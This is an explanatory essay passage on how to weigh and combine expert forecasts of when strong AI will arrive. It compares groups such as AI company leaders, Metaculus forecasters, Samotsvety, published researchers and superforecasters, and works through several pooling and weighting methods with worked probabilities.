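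80,000 Hours holds that expert forecasts neither establish nor rule out that strong AI will arrive soon, because every group of forecasters has some weakness. Even Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who know more about AI than the superforecasters of 2022, is made up of people unusually interested in AI, and their skill at predicting near-term events may not carry over to something as new as strong AI. The review therefore gives some weight to every group, which leaves a range of dates that includes early ones.

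A decision-maker can object that this gives them no number. Forecasts of 2% and 60% both leave strong AI neither established nor excluded, but they would justify very different budgets. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the review, has a partial answer. He mostly prefers to judge the question from the direct evidence about AI progress and uses the experts as a check. That also reduces the risk of double counting, provided that expert opinion based on the same evidence isn't then counted as further support.

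Sceptics argue that experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI, so their numbers carry no information. A weather forecaster's "30%" is meaningful because it has rained on about 30% of the days that got that forecast, but nobody can check a researcher's "30% within ten years" in this way. Sceptics also argue that the estimates reflect the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the size of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked.

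Grace replies in the FAQ that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed that effect only once. Also, ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk. She would expect their estimates to be much lower if further thought had the same effect as the changed wording.

The claim that researchers' answers carry no information about when strong AI will arrive is a strong one. It requires a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, meaning that researchers would be just as likely to give their present answers whether strong AI was five years away or a hundred. But their predicted dates have moved as AI systems improved, which suggests that the answers respond at least crudely to real progress.

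The sceptic can accept this and rightly say that the answers respond to news everyone can read. The value of a survey therefore depends on who is reading it. A minister who hasn't followed AI can learn a lot from seeing that researchers' predicted dates have moved much closer. A reader who already knows what the systems can do has much less to learn, because most of that shift is a reaction to news the reader has already taken into account. That reader can still learn from whatever the researchers know that the news left out.

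### Pooling groups that disagree

A person who wants a number from expert opinion has to decide how to combine the groups. The review by 80,000 Hours gives the year by which each of five groups saw a 25% chance of AGI. To compare them over ten years, we can assume that each group expected the same chance every year. If a group gives a 25% chance within t years, the chance within ten years is:

1 − 0.75^(10/t)

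In the table, t is the number of years from the start of 2025 to the end of the year named. For Metaculus, t is 3 and the result is 62%. The assumption is crude, but it implies that the Metaculus probability would reach 50% in early 2032, close to the 2031 its forecasters gave.

| Group | 25% chance by | Implied chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders (2025) | 2026 | 76% |
| Metaculus forecasters (2025) | 2027 | 62% |
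| Samotsvety (2023) | 2029 | 44% |
| Published AI researchers (2023) | 2032 | 30% |
| Superforecasters (2022) | 2047 | 12% |

Giving each group equal weight produces an average of 45%, but that figure depends on how people are divided into groups. According to the review, company leaders, Metaculus forecasters and Samotsvety all tend to have an unusual interest in AI or belief in it. Counting those three as one group and averaging it with the other two lowers the result to 34%. Splitting the superforecasters into two teams would also lower the average, even if every forecast stayed the same.

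Another option is to give more weight to groups with better records. Todd found that over 18 months, company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it more. If leaders get a weight of 3, superforecasters 1 and everyone else 2, the average is 51%. These weights are arbitrary and based on a short record. Epoch AI found that people with early and late timelines had forecast the events of 2025 about equally well, so those forecasts give no reason to prefer either group.

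A group's leanings can also change. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030, so anyone who discounted the superforecasters because they had previously predicted progress that was too slow would have discounted the group that now expected faster progress.

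If a group's forecasts are reliably early or late, it also makes more sense to correct them than to ignore them, as with the bathroom scale. Doubling the leaders' waiting time and halving the superforecasters' changes their ten-year figures to 51% and 22%. If the other three groups' figures stay the same, the equally weighted average of all five is 42%.

| Method | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
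| Equal weights | 45% |
| Equal weights, with the three AI-focused groups counted as one | 34% |
| Weights by record | 51% |
| Dates corrected by record, then equal weights | 42% |
| Keeping the range | 12–76% |

Keeping the range avoids choosing weights. The range is enough to justify the ministry's contingency plan, but not to decide whether to rebuild the workforce, which had a threshold of 50%. An average of 51% shouldn't decide that either, because another reasonable method gives 34%.

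All of these figures combine forecasts that used different definitions. The leaders' definition was unclear, and the researchers' included physical work, so the average isn't strictly the probability of any one event. The forecasts are also old, and the superforecasters made theirs before ChatGPT. If we treat LEAP's 2026 answers the same way, experts give AGI about a 15% chance within the following ten years and superforecasters about 21%. Those figures come from one panel with a demanding definition, and they fall inside the older range.

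Whether averaging gives the right answer also depends on whether the groups saw the same evidence. Suppose two groups both start at 20%, and each sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises its estimate to 43%. If they saw the same evidence, their average, 43%, is the right combined figure. If they saw entirely separate evidence, the ratios multiply to 9 and the right figure is 69%.

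The groups that forecast strong AI share much of their evidence, since most of them have tried the same public models and read the same results. But company leaders also have private evidence, and a plain average of the forecasts may give it too little weight. Nobody can say how far above the average the combined estimate should be without knowing how much of the leaders' confidence comes from that private evidence.
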